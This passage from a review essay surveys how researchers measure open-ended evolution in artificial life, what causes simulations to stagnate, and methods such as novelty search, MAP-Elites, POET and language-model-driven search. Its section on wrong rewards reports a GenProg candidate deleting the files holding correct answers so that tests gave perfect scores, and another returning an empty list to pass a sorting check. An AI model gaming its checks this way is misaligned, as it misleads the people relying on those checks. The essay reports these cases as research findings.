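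Researchers can also disagree because they count different components. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged that a system could fall into different classes depending on whether the researcher counts genes or whole organisms. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* also changes what the counters record, from a species' presence to its population size. Taylor and colleagues report a more basic problem that David Ackley raised at the York workshop. If researchers fix the components in advance, they will miss the moment when several individuals merge into a new kind of individual, as cells did when they formed animals. Ackley considers such transitions the most important part of open-ended evolution. Channon's procedure deliberately leaves them out. It covers new kinds of entities and interactions, and he advises researchers who study other kinds of open-endedness to collect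 other statistics as well.

### One simulation, two verdicts

The Tree of Life Simulation shows how much depends on the shadow. Its agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, eat one another and clone themselves with mutations. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, ran it 20 times for two million steps each. They chose single values of inherited properties, such as a speed of 3, as components.

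Before comparison with a shadow, total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 of the 20 runs and to level off in 4, while the other 8 were unclear. After the comparison, total and median activity were bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity was almost always zero. Run 1, for example, looks open-ended before the comparison and stagnant after it.

The corrected verdict is more trustworthy, because a raw total can rise when components survive by luck. The corrected totals even fell below zero, which means that the gene values present in the real population had, on balance, persisted better under random selection than under real selection. But this verdict is based on genes, and De Pinho and Sinapayen note that counting individuals or species might change it. They also judged by eye whether each curve was levelling off.

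### Measuring four things instead of one

Dolson and colleagues think that classifying systems as open-ended or not has been mostly unproductive. They treat open-endedness as a matter of degree, and their MODES toolbox measures several aspects of it separately.

The toolbox replaces the shadow with a filter for lineages that last. At a chosen moment the software gives every organism a label, which its descendants inherit. After a set number of generations it checks which labels are still around, and only the organisms that founded those lineages count. The software also simplifies their genomes. It replaces each instruction in turn with a blank one and keeps the instruction only if the replacement lowers fitness, so junk of the kind that Standish found in Tierra drops out. It then calculates four numbers:

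| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Change | How many lasting types were not among the lasting types at the previous check |
| Novelty | How many lasting types were not among those at any earlier check |
| Complexity | The largest number of useful instructions in any lasting type |
| Ecology | How many lasting types there are and how evenly common they are |

The ecology measure is the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each type. It is 0 for a single type, 1 for two equally common types and 2 for four.

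Change and novelty differ when evolution returns to earlier types. Suppose the lasting types are A and B at the first check, A and C at the second, and A and B again at the third. Change is 1 at both later checks. Novelty is 1 at the second check, when C first appears, and 0 at the third, because B already appeared at the first.

Dolson and colleagues found this pattern in a simple model where strings of 20 bits evolve on a fixed landscape of fitness values. In the standard version, both change and novelty almost stopped. When the researchers made organisms that were too similar reduce each other's fitness, change and ecology stayed higher. Novelty at the end of the runs was no higher than in the standard version, apparently because the population kept returning to old genomes. Someone who measured only change would have concluded that penalizing similarity worked.

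In Avida, change and complexity followed different trends when programs had no tasks and competed only to copy themselves efficiently. Complexity rose quickly, fell somewhat and then levelled off, while new lasting types kept appearing at a slowly falling rate. With the nine logic functions as tasks, complexity was still rising when the runs ended.

The filter is easier to use than a shadow, but lineages can pass it by luck. If a population survives, some individual's descendants must survive too, even when selection is completely random. In a population of 1,000 without selection, everyone alive will typically descend from one individual after about 2,000 generations, and that individual passes the filter however ordinary it was. Channon therefore rejects persistence alone as a substitute for a shadow. Dolson and colleagues see the role of chance mostly as an advantage, since random drift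 is part of evolution. But in their bit-string model, the only setting that still reliably produced novelty at the end was a higher mutation rate, which casts some doubt on whether the measure captures creativity.

They also recommend fitting mathematical models to a curve, instead of judging by eye, to decide whether it is bounded. This is more systematic, but it can also fail, as it did with the Avida populations that rose above their fitted ceilings.

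### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Randomness is a hard case for any definition of novelty. A random number generator never stops producing new sequences, but nobody thinks it is creative. The activity statistics easily rule it out because its numbers do not persist. But persistence makes less sense as a test for a system that produces theorems or programs, which do not die out.

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest a definition that does not need persistence in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. An observer looks at a system's products in order and tries to predict later ones. Write L(t, T) for the error that the observer should expect when predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

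- Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is a later product T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: for every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

The novelty condition means that, whatever the observer has seen so far, something harder to predict is still to come. The learnability condition means that seeing more products always makes the later ones easier to predict.

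If the random number generator is a fair die and the observer doesn't know that it is fair, early rolls improve the observer's predictions, and the error falls towards log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits per roll. So the die is learnable. But for someone who has seen 100 rolls, roll 200 and roll 1,000,000 are equally hard to predict, which violates the novelty condition. If somebody keeps swapping the die for others that are loaded in arbitrary ways, there may always be surprises, but seeing the old dice doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails. Hughes and colleagues make the same argument about a television that shows static and then switches between unrelated channels.

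The definition handles randomness well, but whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A person who reads Wikipedia in a well-chosen order might find it open-ended until their memory is full. After that, they forget what they need for the harder articles, so Wikipedia is no longer learnable for them, even though it has not changed. Similarly, if people cannot follow Geb's later behaviour well enough to get better at predicting it, Geb is not open-ended for them, even though it passes the activity test.

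Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, counts as open-ended for about a month of training. Its novelty then levels off because of limits on the tasks and on the size of its neural network. A language model trained on a fixed dataset does not meet the definition for any observer who can model that dataset, but Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on new data, or adding new material to the model's prompt, could change this.

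### Information that is worth having

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability are not enough to make a system open-ended, because an agent could keep producing strategies that are both new and learnable without getting better at anything. Their definition is based on how much useful information an agent can keep acquiring.

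They work with "bandit" problems, named after slot machines. At each step an agent picks an action and receives a reward, which depends on the action, on noise and on hidden facts about the environment, written θ. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ as

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A with an average reward of at least ρ

where I(θ; A) is the mutual information, which measures how much the choice of action depends on the hidden facts. Put simply, B(ρ) is the least an agent has to know to do that well. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the steps so far, grows at least in proportion to time.

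Three bits are enough to specify any one of eight levers, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed 3 and the environment is not open-ended. The agent may still learn far more than 3 bits. If a lever's reward is always the same arbitrary real number, a single pull reveals infinitely many digits, but nearly all of them are useless for deciding which lever to pull.

A random number generator fails for the same reason if its numbers have no effect on the reward. A harder version has infinitely many levers, and a random number generator sets the average payout of each one independently. There is always another lever to try, and it may be better than all the others. Even so, Zhu and Van Roy prove that the average bit-equivalent after T steps is at most the logarithm of T, or about 20 bits after a million pulls. They suggest that the weak connection between levers prevents steady growth in useful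 information.

Their example of an open-ended environment has infinitely many switches instead. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of switches, and the reward is the sum of those switches' hidden values plus noise. The values average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on. What the agent learns about one good switch stays useful when it finds the next, and the useful information grows in proportion to time.

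The environment stays open-ended even when an S-shaped function squeezes the average reward between 0 and 1. The agent's score must then flatten as it approaches 1, although the agent keeps acquiring useful information at a steady rate. Anyone who judges a research loop only by its score on a test with a maximum could mistake this plateau for stagnation.

The definition applies only to environments with a reward, though, so it cannot classify Tierra, where nobody defined one. It can also contradict the observer-based definition. Hughes and colleagues consider the Go program AlphaGo open-ended under the observer-based definition because human players can learn from its strategies but keep losing to new ones. But if we treat the choice of a Go-playing program as a single action in a bandit problem, the environment is not open-ended under the reward-based definition. Only finitely many programs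 fit in a given computer's memory, so the bit-equivalent has a limit. As in Avida, though, that limit may be too high to matter.

### Where the field agrees

Artificial life researchers agree more than the number of tests for open-endedness suggests. In their *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report considerable agreement that open-ended evolution should be defined by what a system visibly does, the main signs being a continuing supply of new adaptations and continuing growth in complexity. There is less agreement, they report, about which mechanisms produce these signs. Researchers also largely accept that there are several kinds of open-endedness, so two people who disagree about a system may be asking about different kinds. According to Dolson and colleagues, researchers agree that nobody is close to building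 a fully open-ended system.

This agreement has not spread far beyond the field. Two years after the editorial, Zhu and Van Roy wrote that no coherent definition of open-endedness existed. Artificial life researchers also continue to propose new measures. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that is zero for a system that settles into a single repeating pattern. It grows with the number and persistence of the different patterns a system passes through.

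Some researchers doubt that any fixed measure can work. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) cites an argument by Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham that a truly open-ended system will eventually do things that no measure chosen in advance can capture. Hughes and colleagues disagree and consider measurement both possible and important. Stepney and Hickinbotham still recommend measurement, starting with general measures and then designing specific ones for whatever the system turns out to do. Channon and colleagues also endorse using both kinds.

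A shortage of good examples makes it hard to choose between the measures. The editorial describes Bedau's proposal to select a set of model systems, apply the competing measures to each and compare the results. So far, most measures have been tried on only a few systems, often by the people who designed the measure or the system. Until that changes, a claim that a closed loop has stagnated means little unless it names the measure, because a loop that has stopped growing more complex may still be producing novelty.

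## What have experiments shown to cause stagnation?

The second premise of the argument is that artificial life systems stagnated because of general features of closed loops. Testing this requires experiments in which researchers change one thing about a system and run it again. Comparing failed systems cannot show why they stagnated, because any two of them differ in dozens of ways.

In *What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria want to build the field around such experiments. They consider open-endedness too vague to measure progress towards, so they propose measuring the obstacles to continued innovation instead. Researchers can test a suspected obstacle by adding or removing it and seeing whether new things stop or start appearing. The MODES toolbox grew out of this proposal, and Dolson and colleagues regard obstacles and signs of open-endedness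 as two views of the same problem.

Researchers have varied some of the suspected causes in experiments, and stagnation appeared or disappeared as a result. Other suspected causes are only known to correlate with stagnation, and the rest are conjectures based on theory.

### Unrewarded stepping stones

A stepping stone is an intermediate result that makes a later, harder one reachable. The clearest experiment on them is the Avida study by Lenski and colleagues, in which EQU was the hardest of nine logic functions. Each population evolved for about 16,000 generations, starting from 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but perform none of the functions.

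The researchers varied only the rewards. Some populations could earn extra processor time for all nine functions, and others only for EQU. In a third group, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions. There are 36 ways to do this, and they ran ten populations for each.

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
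| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they produced an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. They produced more because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster.

Avida keeps a complete family tree, so the researchers could see why the simpler functions mattered. In the population they studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and blanking out any one of 35 of them stopped it from performing EQU. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU because selection had already preserved most of the parts for their role in those functions. When the simpler functions are not rewarded, selection does not preserve those parts before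 EQU is complete.

No particular simpler function was essential to evolving EQU. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 sets of rewards, and each simpler function was missing from the immediate parent of at least one of the 23 first programs to perform EQU. But all of those parents could perform at least four simpler functions.

Some of the steps also reduced fitness. In the closely studied population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that exact genome. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first EQU program, the program could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. A loop that discards every candidate worse than its parent would have lost all three routes to EQU.

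This is strong experimental evidence, but it concerns only one target. Zero successes in 50 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent, and longer runs might have succeeded. The size of the proposer's steps also matters. Lenski and his co-authors wrote a 19-instruction program for EQU by hand. Missing stepping stones are therefore an obstacle to any search whose steps are small relative to the distance it has to cover. A proposer that can write a whole solution at once meets the obstacle only on harder problems.

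### A world that runs out of opportunities

Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a flat world of coloured pixels, to test their four conditions for open-ended evolution. Its creatures are coloured shapes, each steered by a neural network that receives the colours around it. A creature gets one chance to plant itself and can have offspring only if it succeeds. It succeeds if its mix of colours is close enough to the mix on the ground under and in front of it. Its body then stays there for the rest of the run and becomes ground for others. At first, the only colours are along the border, so every planted creature with new colours makes new places for later ones to plant themselves.

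The 2014 experiment tested the condition that evolution must keep creating new opportunities. In the control runs, Soros and Stanley made the creatures unable to sense each other, so planted bodies no longer counted as ground. They did ten normal runs and ten control runs, using two starting creatures, and stopped each run after 50,000 reproductions. The population spread to new places and colours in every normal run but in none of the control runs. The creatures' routes also varied more in the normal runs. With one starting creature, the average variance of their positions was 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the control runs. With the other, it was 1,579 and 625.

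This result is clear but hard to interpret. Planted bodies are both places to plant and landmarks that later creatures can learn to steer by, and the control removed both, so it doesn't separate their effects. The variance also measures how much behaviour varied, not whether new behaviour kept appearing.

Avida provides a second test because people supply its opportunities, in the form of tasks. Dolson and colleagues ran their comparison of Avida with and without tasks 30 times at each of three population sizes, from 500 to 2,000 programs, and complexity generally kept rising only with tasks. Experiments in two quite different systems have therefore shown that an exhausted environment can cause stagnation.

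Changing the environment doesn't always help. Dolson and colleagues also switched the fitness landscape for their 20-bit strings between two fixed options every 500 generations, which added only one more problem to solve. Each switch set off a burst of change that died down quickly as the population converged again.

### Entry conditions that are too strict or missing

Another of the four conditions is a nontrivial criterion for reproducing. Soros, Cheney and Stanley tested this in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* by varying how closely a Chromaria creature must match the ground to reproduce. In one group of runs, they dropped the requirement and gave every creature an offspring. All 50 runs started from the same creature and lasted 350,000 reproductions, which took five to seven days per run.

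To measure variety, they divided the possible colour mixes into 216 types. They counted how many types ever appeared in a run, and how many separate clusters of neighbouring types the breeding population occupied at any one time.

| Required match | Runs | Colour types that appeared, of 216 | Average number of clusters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.3 | The world hardly changed |
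| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 | Steady, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.6 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None | 10 | 216 | 12.2 | The creatures stopped planting and the world froze |

Under the strict rule, creatures with unusual colours rarely find ground that matches, so the population stays close to the magenta, blue and white it started with. Without any rule, a creature has offspring whatever it does, so selection no longer removes mutations that damage behaviour. Eventually many creatures crashed into walls and none tried to plant, although every attempt would have succeeded.

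This is probably the cleanest manipulation of the group, since the first three settings differ in a single number. However, the strict runs may have been slow rather than stagnant, and Soros and colleagues suggest that a designer could compensate for an overly strict criterion by running the world for longer. The runs without a criterion stagnated in the sense that behaviour decayed and nothing new appeared on the ground, but judged by colour alone they were the most varied of all.

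The share of creatures that managed to plant roughly doubled over time under all three rules, even the strict one, which left creatures little room to become anything else. A population can therefore get better at passing a test while it stagnates.

Soros later extended these tests in her dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018). According to Dolson and colleagues, she removed three of the four conditions in controlled experiments, including the one that individuals must decide for themselves how they interact with the world. She found strong evidence that Chromaria needs all three for change and novelty. This supports the theory, but a co-author of the theory designed Chromaria to meet its conditions.

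### Loss of diversity

Loss of diversity may cause stagnation, since populations that stagnate are often uniform, but the evidence is only correlational. The two runs of Geb that stagnated had only one species left. In Chromaria's strict runs, the creatures became much alike and the world hardly changed, but the strict rule could have caused both.

The most direct test so far went against the suspicion that losing diversity causes stagnation. In the MODES experiments, a penalty on similar bit strings increased diversity but brought no more novelty at the end. Chromaria without an entry condition had the greatest variety of colours and still stagnated. So diversity is not enough to prevent stagnation. Its loss may still be a cause in richer worlds, because the MODES strings had only 20 bits. There are about a million such strings, and a population can soon find the best ones nearby.

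### Too little room

The second premise, that the cause of stagnation is not peculiar to small memories, would be false if the older systems stagnated because they were small. This can be tested in Geb, where two settings limit how complex agents can become: the side length of the square world, which caps the population at its square, and the maximum number of neurons per agent.

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon combined side lengths of 10, 20, 40 and 80 with limits of 20, 40, 80 and 160 neurons. He ran each combination 20 times, and some runs took years of computing. He counted the different genes involved in developing each agent's neural network, and took the highest count as the population's maximum complexity.

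When Channon raised only one of the limits, complexity rose and then levelled off. It kept rising when he raised both together, as far as he was able to test. The formula he fitted can be rewritten as

C = a + b × ln(Lm / (L + m))

where C is the maximum complexity, L is the side length, m is the limit on neurons, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If L and m are both 20, the fraction in the brackets is 10. Raising m alone can never bring it above 20, however many neurons an agent may have. Doubling both L and m brings it to 20 immediately, and the next doubling brings it to 40. Unlimited neurons in the old world are thus worth no more than one doubling of both limits.

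The two tests that raised only one limit also rule out some trivial explanations. A larger population contains more agents, so its most complex member might be more complex just by chance. Larger brains might accumulate useless genes. If either were the whole explanation, raising that limit alone should have kept complexity rising.

Varying these limits shows that lack of room held Geb back. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020), which argues for building artificial life on larger parallel computers, cites the result as evidence that computing power partly limits such systems. But each doubling of both limits adds only the same number of genes, while the maximum population quadruples. Ten equal steps in complexity would therefore require about a million times as many agents, each with about a thousand times the neurons. Channon concludes that reaching anything like the complexity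 of living things in a feasible time will almost certainly need a faster kind of growth.

Allowing a larger population may also do little when something else is scarcer. In the version of Avida without tasks, raising the population from 500 to 2,000 had no clear effect on how fast lasting types changed. With nine tasks, it had a slight effect, mostly early in the run. Limited computing power is a cause of stagnation in at least one system, but these experiments give little reason to think it is the only one.

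### Encodings that cannot express anything more complex

A system also stagnates if parents cannot produce offspring more complex than themselves. Von Neumann worked out how a machine could produce more complex offspring, and Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* uses his design to analyse artificial life systems. The machine's constructor builds whatever a description specifies, and its copier duplicates a description without interpreting it. A controller runs the copier, then the constructor, and attaches the copied description to the new machine.

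Write φ(X) for the description of X. If the machine carries a description of itself plus some additional device D, then

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C + D) → A + B + C + D + φ(A + B + C + D)

The offspring has a part its parent lacked and carries the description needed to pass that part on. A mutation in the description of D changes D in later generations but leaves the machinery of reproduction intact, so evolution can safely vary D.

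Tierra has only part of this design. A program's instructions serve as the description, but the constructor and the controller belong to the simulated processor, which Ray fixed in advance, so evolution can change the programs but not how the system interprets them. Taylor also blames the limited ways in which Tierra's programs can interact, and suspects that such systems can produce only more of the same, such as more efficient code. An older example is the world of self-copying numbers that Nils Barricelli designed in the early 1950s. The numbers mutated, but Barricelli saw that they would always remain plain numbers, because they could do nothing except copy themselves and mutate.

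Experiments have tested only the simplest version of this idea. When Dolson and colleagues lengthened their bit strings from 20 bits to 100, maximum complexity rose far above its previous limit. This was inevitable because complexity in that model cannot exceed the number of bits. It is still a conjecture that an interpreter that could evolve would have kept Tierra from stagnating.

### Rewards for the wrong thing

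An evaluator can also reward something other than what its designer wanted. In 1994, the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by how fast they moved, hoping they would walk or crawl. Some instead evolved tall, stiff bodies and fell over, which gave them a high speed during the short trial. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before scoring began.

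GenProg, a system that uses evolution to repair faulty software, found similar shortcuts. The tests for one broken sorting program checked only whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the faulty test then gave it and its competitors perfect scores. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected these stories and many others in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

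Such shortcuts can cause stagnation because selection cannot improve on a perfect score, even if the real problem remains unsolved. The evidence for this is weaker than for stepping stones or entry conditions. Researchers remember these cases because they are surprising, so a collection of them does not show how often the problem occurs. Sims's correction is the closest to an experimental manipulation, since falling no longer scored well after he changed the scoring, but it was a fix, not a controlled experiment. It is well documented that wrong rewards produce useless winners, but it is a conjecture that they explain much of the stagnation in artificial life. They cannot explain stagnation in Tierra, where nobody scored the programs.

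In all of these cases, a person noticed the error. Sims could see his creatures fall, and the programmers read the repaired code. A closed loop would have to detect the error without a person, even though the error is in its own evaluator.

### Do the causes add up to a general theory?

Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, tries to fit the many suggested causes into one list. He proposes five requirements, which he considers necessary and also sufficient, meaning that a system that meets all five will be open-ended. He argues for them from biology and from earlier artificial worlds, and offers no new experiment. The results above test parts of his list:

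| Requirement | What happens without it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals robust enough to reproduce | Individuals disrupt one another before evolution can get going | Correlation: evolution lasted in Tierra, where programs cannot overwrite each other, but not in the earlier game Core War, where they could |
| A medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions | The system runs out of possible forms | Manipulation in Geb, but only of size |
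| Parents that can have more complex offspring | Complexity cannot build up | Conjecture, apart from limits that hold by construction |
| Mutations that often lead to other viable individuals | The population gets stuck at a local optimum | Manipulation in Avida, through rewards for simpler functions |
| A continuing drive to change | The population settles down | Manipulation in Chromaria, by hiding the creatures from each other |

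Taylor uses "drive" to mean selection whose direction keeps changing, mainly because other individuals are evolving too. Some of the requirements are loose enough that specialists interpret them differently. Taylor objects in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020) that fellow researcher Hintze misinterpreted several of them.

These experiments partly support the second premise. Rewarding only the final result, setting too strict an entry condition and offering a fixed set of opportunities are all choices about the evaluator or the environment. A designer could make the same choices in a much larger system, so these causes do not seem peculiar to small programs. But the experiments covered only four simulated systems, and in all of them the proposer was blind mutation or something close to it. They show that these features can stop a closed loop, but they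 do not show that every closed loop has them. The Geb results also show that small size was at least part of the problem in that world.

Researchers know even less about whether removing the known causes would be enough to prevent stagnation. Chromaria was designed to meet all four of Soros and Stanley's conditions, and under the moderate entry rule it kept changing until the runs ended. But as the ground filled with more complicated patterns, its colours became harder to use as signals. Some creatures stopped responding to them, moved in a smooth arc until they faced a certain direction, and planted themselves there.

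## Which remedies have kept systems going for longer?

If a badly chosen reward or a fixed set of opportunities can stop a system, changing either should keep it going for longer. Researchers have built several search methods based on this idea, first with simulated robots and more recently with language models.

### Rewarding whatever is new

A goal can point a search in the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart looks like the way out, but you have to push them together first, and a search that rewards only visible progress never rewards that step. Their remedy, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. The score of a behaviour x is its "sparseness":

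ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours most similar to x, taken from the current population and an archive of past behaviours. If k is 3, distances of 1, 2 and 3 give a score of 2, while distances of 10, 12 and 14 give a score of 12 and make the candidate more likely to have offspring. Behaviours that score above a threshold enter the archive, so later candidates gain little by repeating them.

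Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes whose dead ends lead close to the goal. A small neural network steered each robot, and evolution could add neurons and connections to it. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal. The novelty version rewarded them for finishing far from where others had finished, and a control version picked parents at random. Each version ran 40 times per maze and tested up to 250,000 robots per run.

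| What the search rewarded | Medium maze: runs that succeeded | Medium maze: average robots tested before success | Hard maze: runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better than random choice. Novelty search also did better than rewarding progress when two-legged robots had to learn to walk.

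The method depends on how the researcher describes behaviour, but the description can be quite crude. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into 16 squares and treated all finishing points in a square as the same, the search took about three times as long but still nearly always succeeded. Recording 200 positions along each robot's route, instead of only the last, made no significant difference. But when they described a robot only by its distance from the goal, just 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Robots in different parts of the maze then looked identical, so the search lost intermediate behaviours that could have led to the goal.

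They also removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and goal-driven search in 2. A robot could now finish somewhere new by driving off at a slightly different angle, without learning to get around walls as it must in a closed maze. The outer walls therefore make novelty useful, but they also ensure that it runs out, because robots will eventually have finished everywhere in the maze.

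### Keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search rewards new behaviour regardless of how well it performs, whereas quality-diversity search looks for candidates that are both different and good. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known version, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a performance measure and a few features, then divides the space of feature values into a grid. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random occupied cell, mutates the candidate in it, and works out which cell the offspring belongs in. The offspring takes that cell if the cell is empty or its occupant performs worse.

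Suppose the candidates are robots, performance is speed, and the features are height and weight. Two random robots start the search:

| Event | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | empty | empty | 3 |
| The tall, heavy robot has a tall, light offspring with speed 2 | 5 | empty | 2 | 3 |
| The tall, light robot has a tall, light offspring with speed 6 | 5 | empty | 6 | 3 |
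| That offspring has a short, light offspring with speed 8 | 8 | empty | 6 | 3 |
| The robot with speed 8 has a short, light offspring with speed 7 | 8 | empty | 6 | 3 |

A search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded the robot with speed 2, whose grandchild later replaced the fastest robot. The algorithm kept it because no other robot competed for its cell. The robot with speed 7 was much faster but got no cell because a better robot of its kind already existed.

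Mouret and Clune's largest test of this kind evolved soft robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes and scored them on the distance they covered in ten simulated seconds. The axes of the 128 by 128 grid were the share of the available space that the robot filled and its share of stiff, bone-like material. With the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid than either an ordinary evolutionary algorithm or one that also rewarded diversity. Its best robot was not significantly faster than theirs. In the cells it did fill, its robots were on average further from the best known for that cell, probably because it spread its evaluations over so many cells. Only 20 of the 30 runs had finished, and Mouret and Clune call all their data preliminary.

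Mouret and Clune found a clearer advantage on another task, in which small neural networks had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. MAP-Elites also produced the best single network on this task. When they traced the ancestors of four successful networks, the lines of descent passed through distant parts of the grid. This supports the idea that networks in one cell can be stepping stones to better networks in another.

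However, MAP-Elites cannot add a new kind of cell, so Mouret and Clune write that by definition it "cannot exhibit open-ended evolution". In nature, organisms create new niches while filling old ones, as when beavers build ponds where other species can live.

### Inventing problems along with solutions

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, creates its own niches. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and each has its own obstacle course. A run starts with an easy course and repeats three steps:

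1. POET randomly alters courses whose walkers are doing well. It discards the results that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and adds the most unusual of the rest.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tests each walker on other courses, and copies it to any course where it beats the current walker.

The original POET, from 2019, described a course with a few numbers, such as the height of its stumps and the width of its gaps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Evolution can enlarge this network, so in principle the network can produce any landscape.

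They then needed another way to tell how unusual a course is, because there were no longer any stumps or gaps to compare. They ranked all walkers by their performance on each course and compared the rankings. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. A course with high stumps counts as new because it changes the order of the walkers.

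Wang and colleagues measured continued progress with the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", or ANNECS. A new course counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every walker the run has produced so far, including archived ones, and if the system later solves it. This excludes impossible courses and repeats of old challenges.

In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, although a little more slowly after 30,000. These are medians of five runs, and a 60,000-iteration run takes about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn, not to a shortage of new ones.

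This comparison changed the landscapes and the algorithm together. Wang and colleagues also tested the algorithmic changes separately on the old landscapes, but measured only how much computing POET needed to reach the same difficulty. Using the rankings took 82 percent more computing than using the hand-picked numbers, and a stricter rule for copying walkers reduced the computing by about 20 percent. So it is not certain which change ended the plateau. The new landscapes are the most likely cause, because the old ones allowed only a few types of obstacle.

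Another experiment tested whether walkers need to train on other courses first. From each of five runs, Wang and colleagues took a difficult course from each of the early, middle and late stages and trained new walkers on it directly, with as much computing as POET had used to solve it. They tried two standard training algorithms, including the one POET uses. Both could solve early courses, but neither solved any late one. Training that started on flat ground and raised the obstacles in steps of 2 percent did not match POET's results either.

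The test somewhat favours POET because the researchers chose only courses that POET had solved. Another method might have solved courses that POET did not. Still, the same training algorithm succeeded inside POET and failed outside it, which is good evidence that stepping stones from other courses mattered.

Wang and colleagues expect even Enhanced POET to stop eventually, when it can invent nothing more that its walkers are physically able to cross.

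### Language models as judges and inventors

A course that reorders the walkers is different, but it may still be pointless. Novelty search failed in the open maze for the same reason, and the problem gets worse as the space of possible tasks grows. People have an intuition for which new things are interesting, but nobody has turned it into a formula. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using a language model instead, since a model trained on a large amount of human writing should have absorbed some of that intuition. The system concentrates on tasks that its agent can learn and that the language model also rates as interesting.

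In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also invents the tasks and writes the code for each one. The archive of earlier tasks is too large for the model's prompt, so the system gives it a small batch of related tasks to build on. A model then judges whether the new task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in the archive. The paper compares this process to a researcher getting an idea from a few papers and then checking the literature. The separate check is useful because judging a solution is often easier for a model than producing one.

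*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to artificial life itself. Its system, ASAL, uses a model trained on images and text to evaluate videos of simulations, a job that researchers had mostly done by trial and error. ASAL can search for a simulation that matches a description, one that keeps producing new things over time, or a varied collection. It works on several kinds of artificial world and found previously unseen lifeforms in two of them, flocking agents and Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life. The paper also reports new cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to their neighbours' states) that are "open-ended like Conway's Game of Life".

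The Game of Life is a modest standard for open-endedness. It has fixed rules, and on a finite grid it has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat itself. From a random start, it usually settles into still shapes and short cycles. So although ASAL is evidence that a model can find interesting worlds, it is weaker evidence that any of them would stay interesting.

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes ASAL++, a later system designed to keep the search itself going. A second model proposes a new target, ASAL searches Lenia for a simulation that meets it, and the process repeats. A person no longer has to supply each target, but the targets now depend on what the second model can generate.

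### A world inhabited by language models

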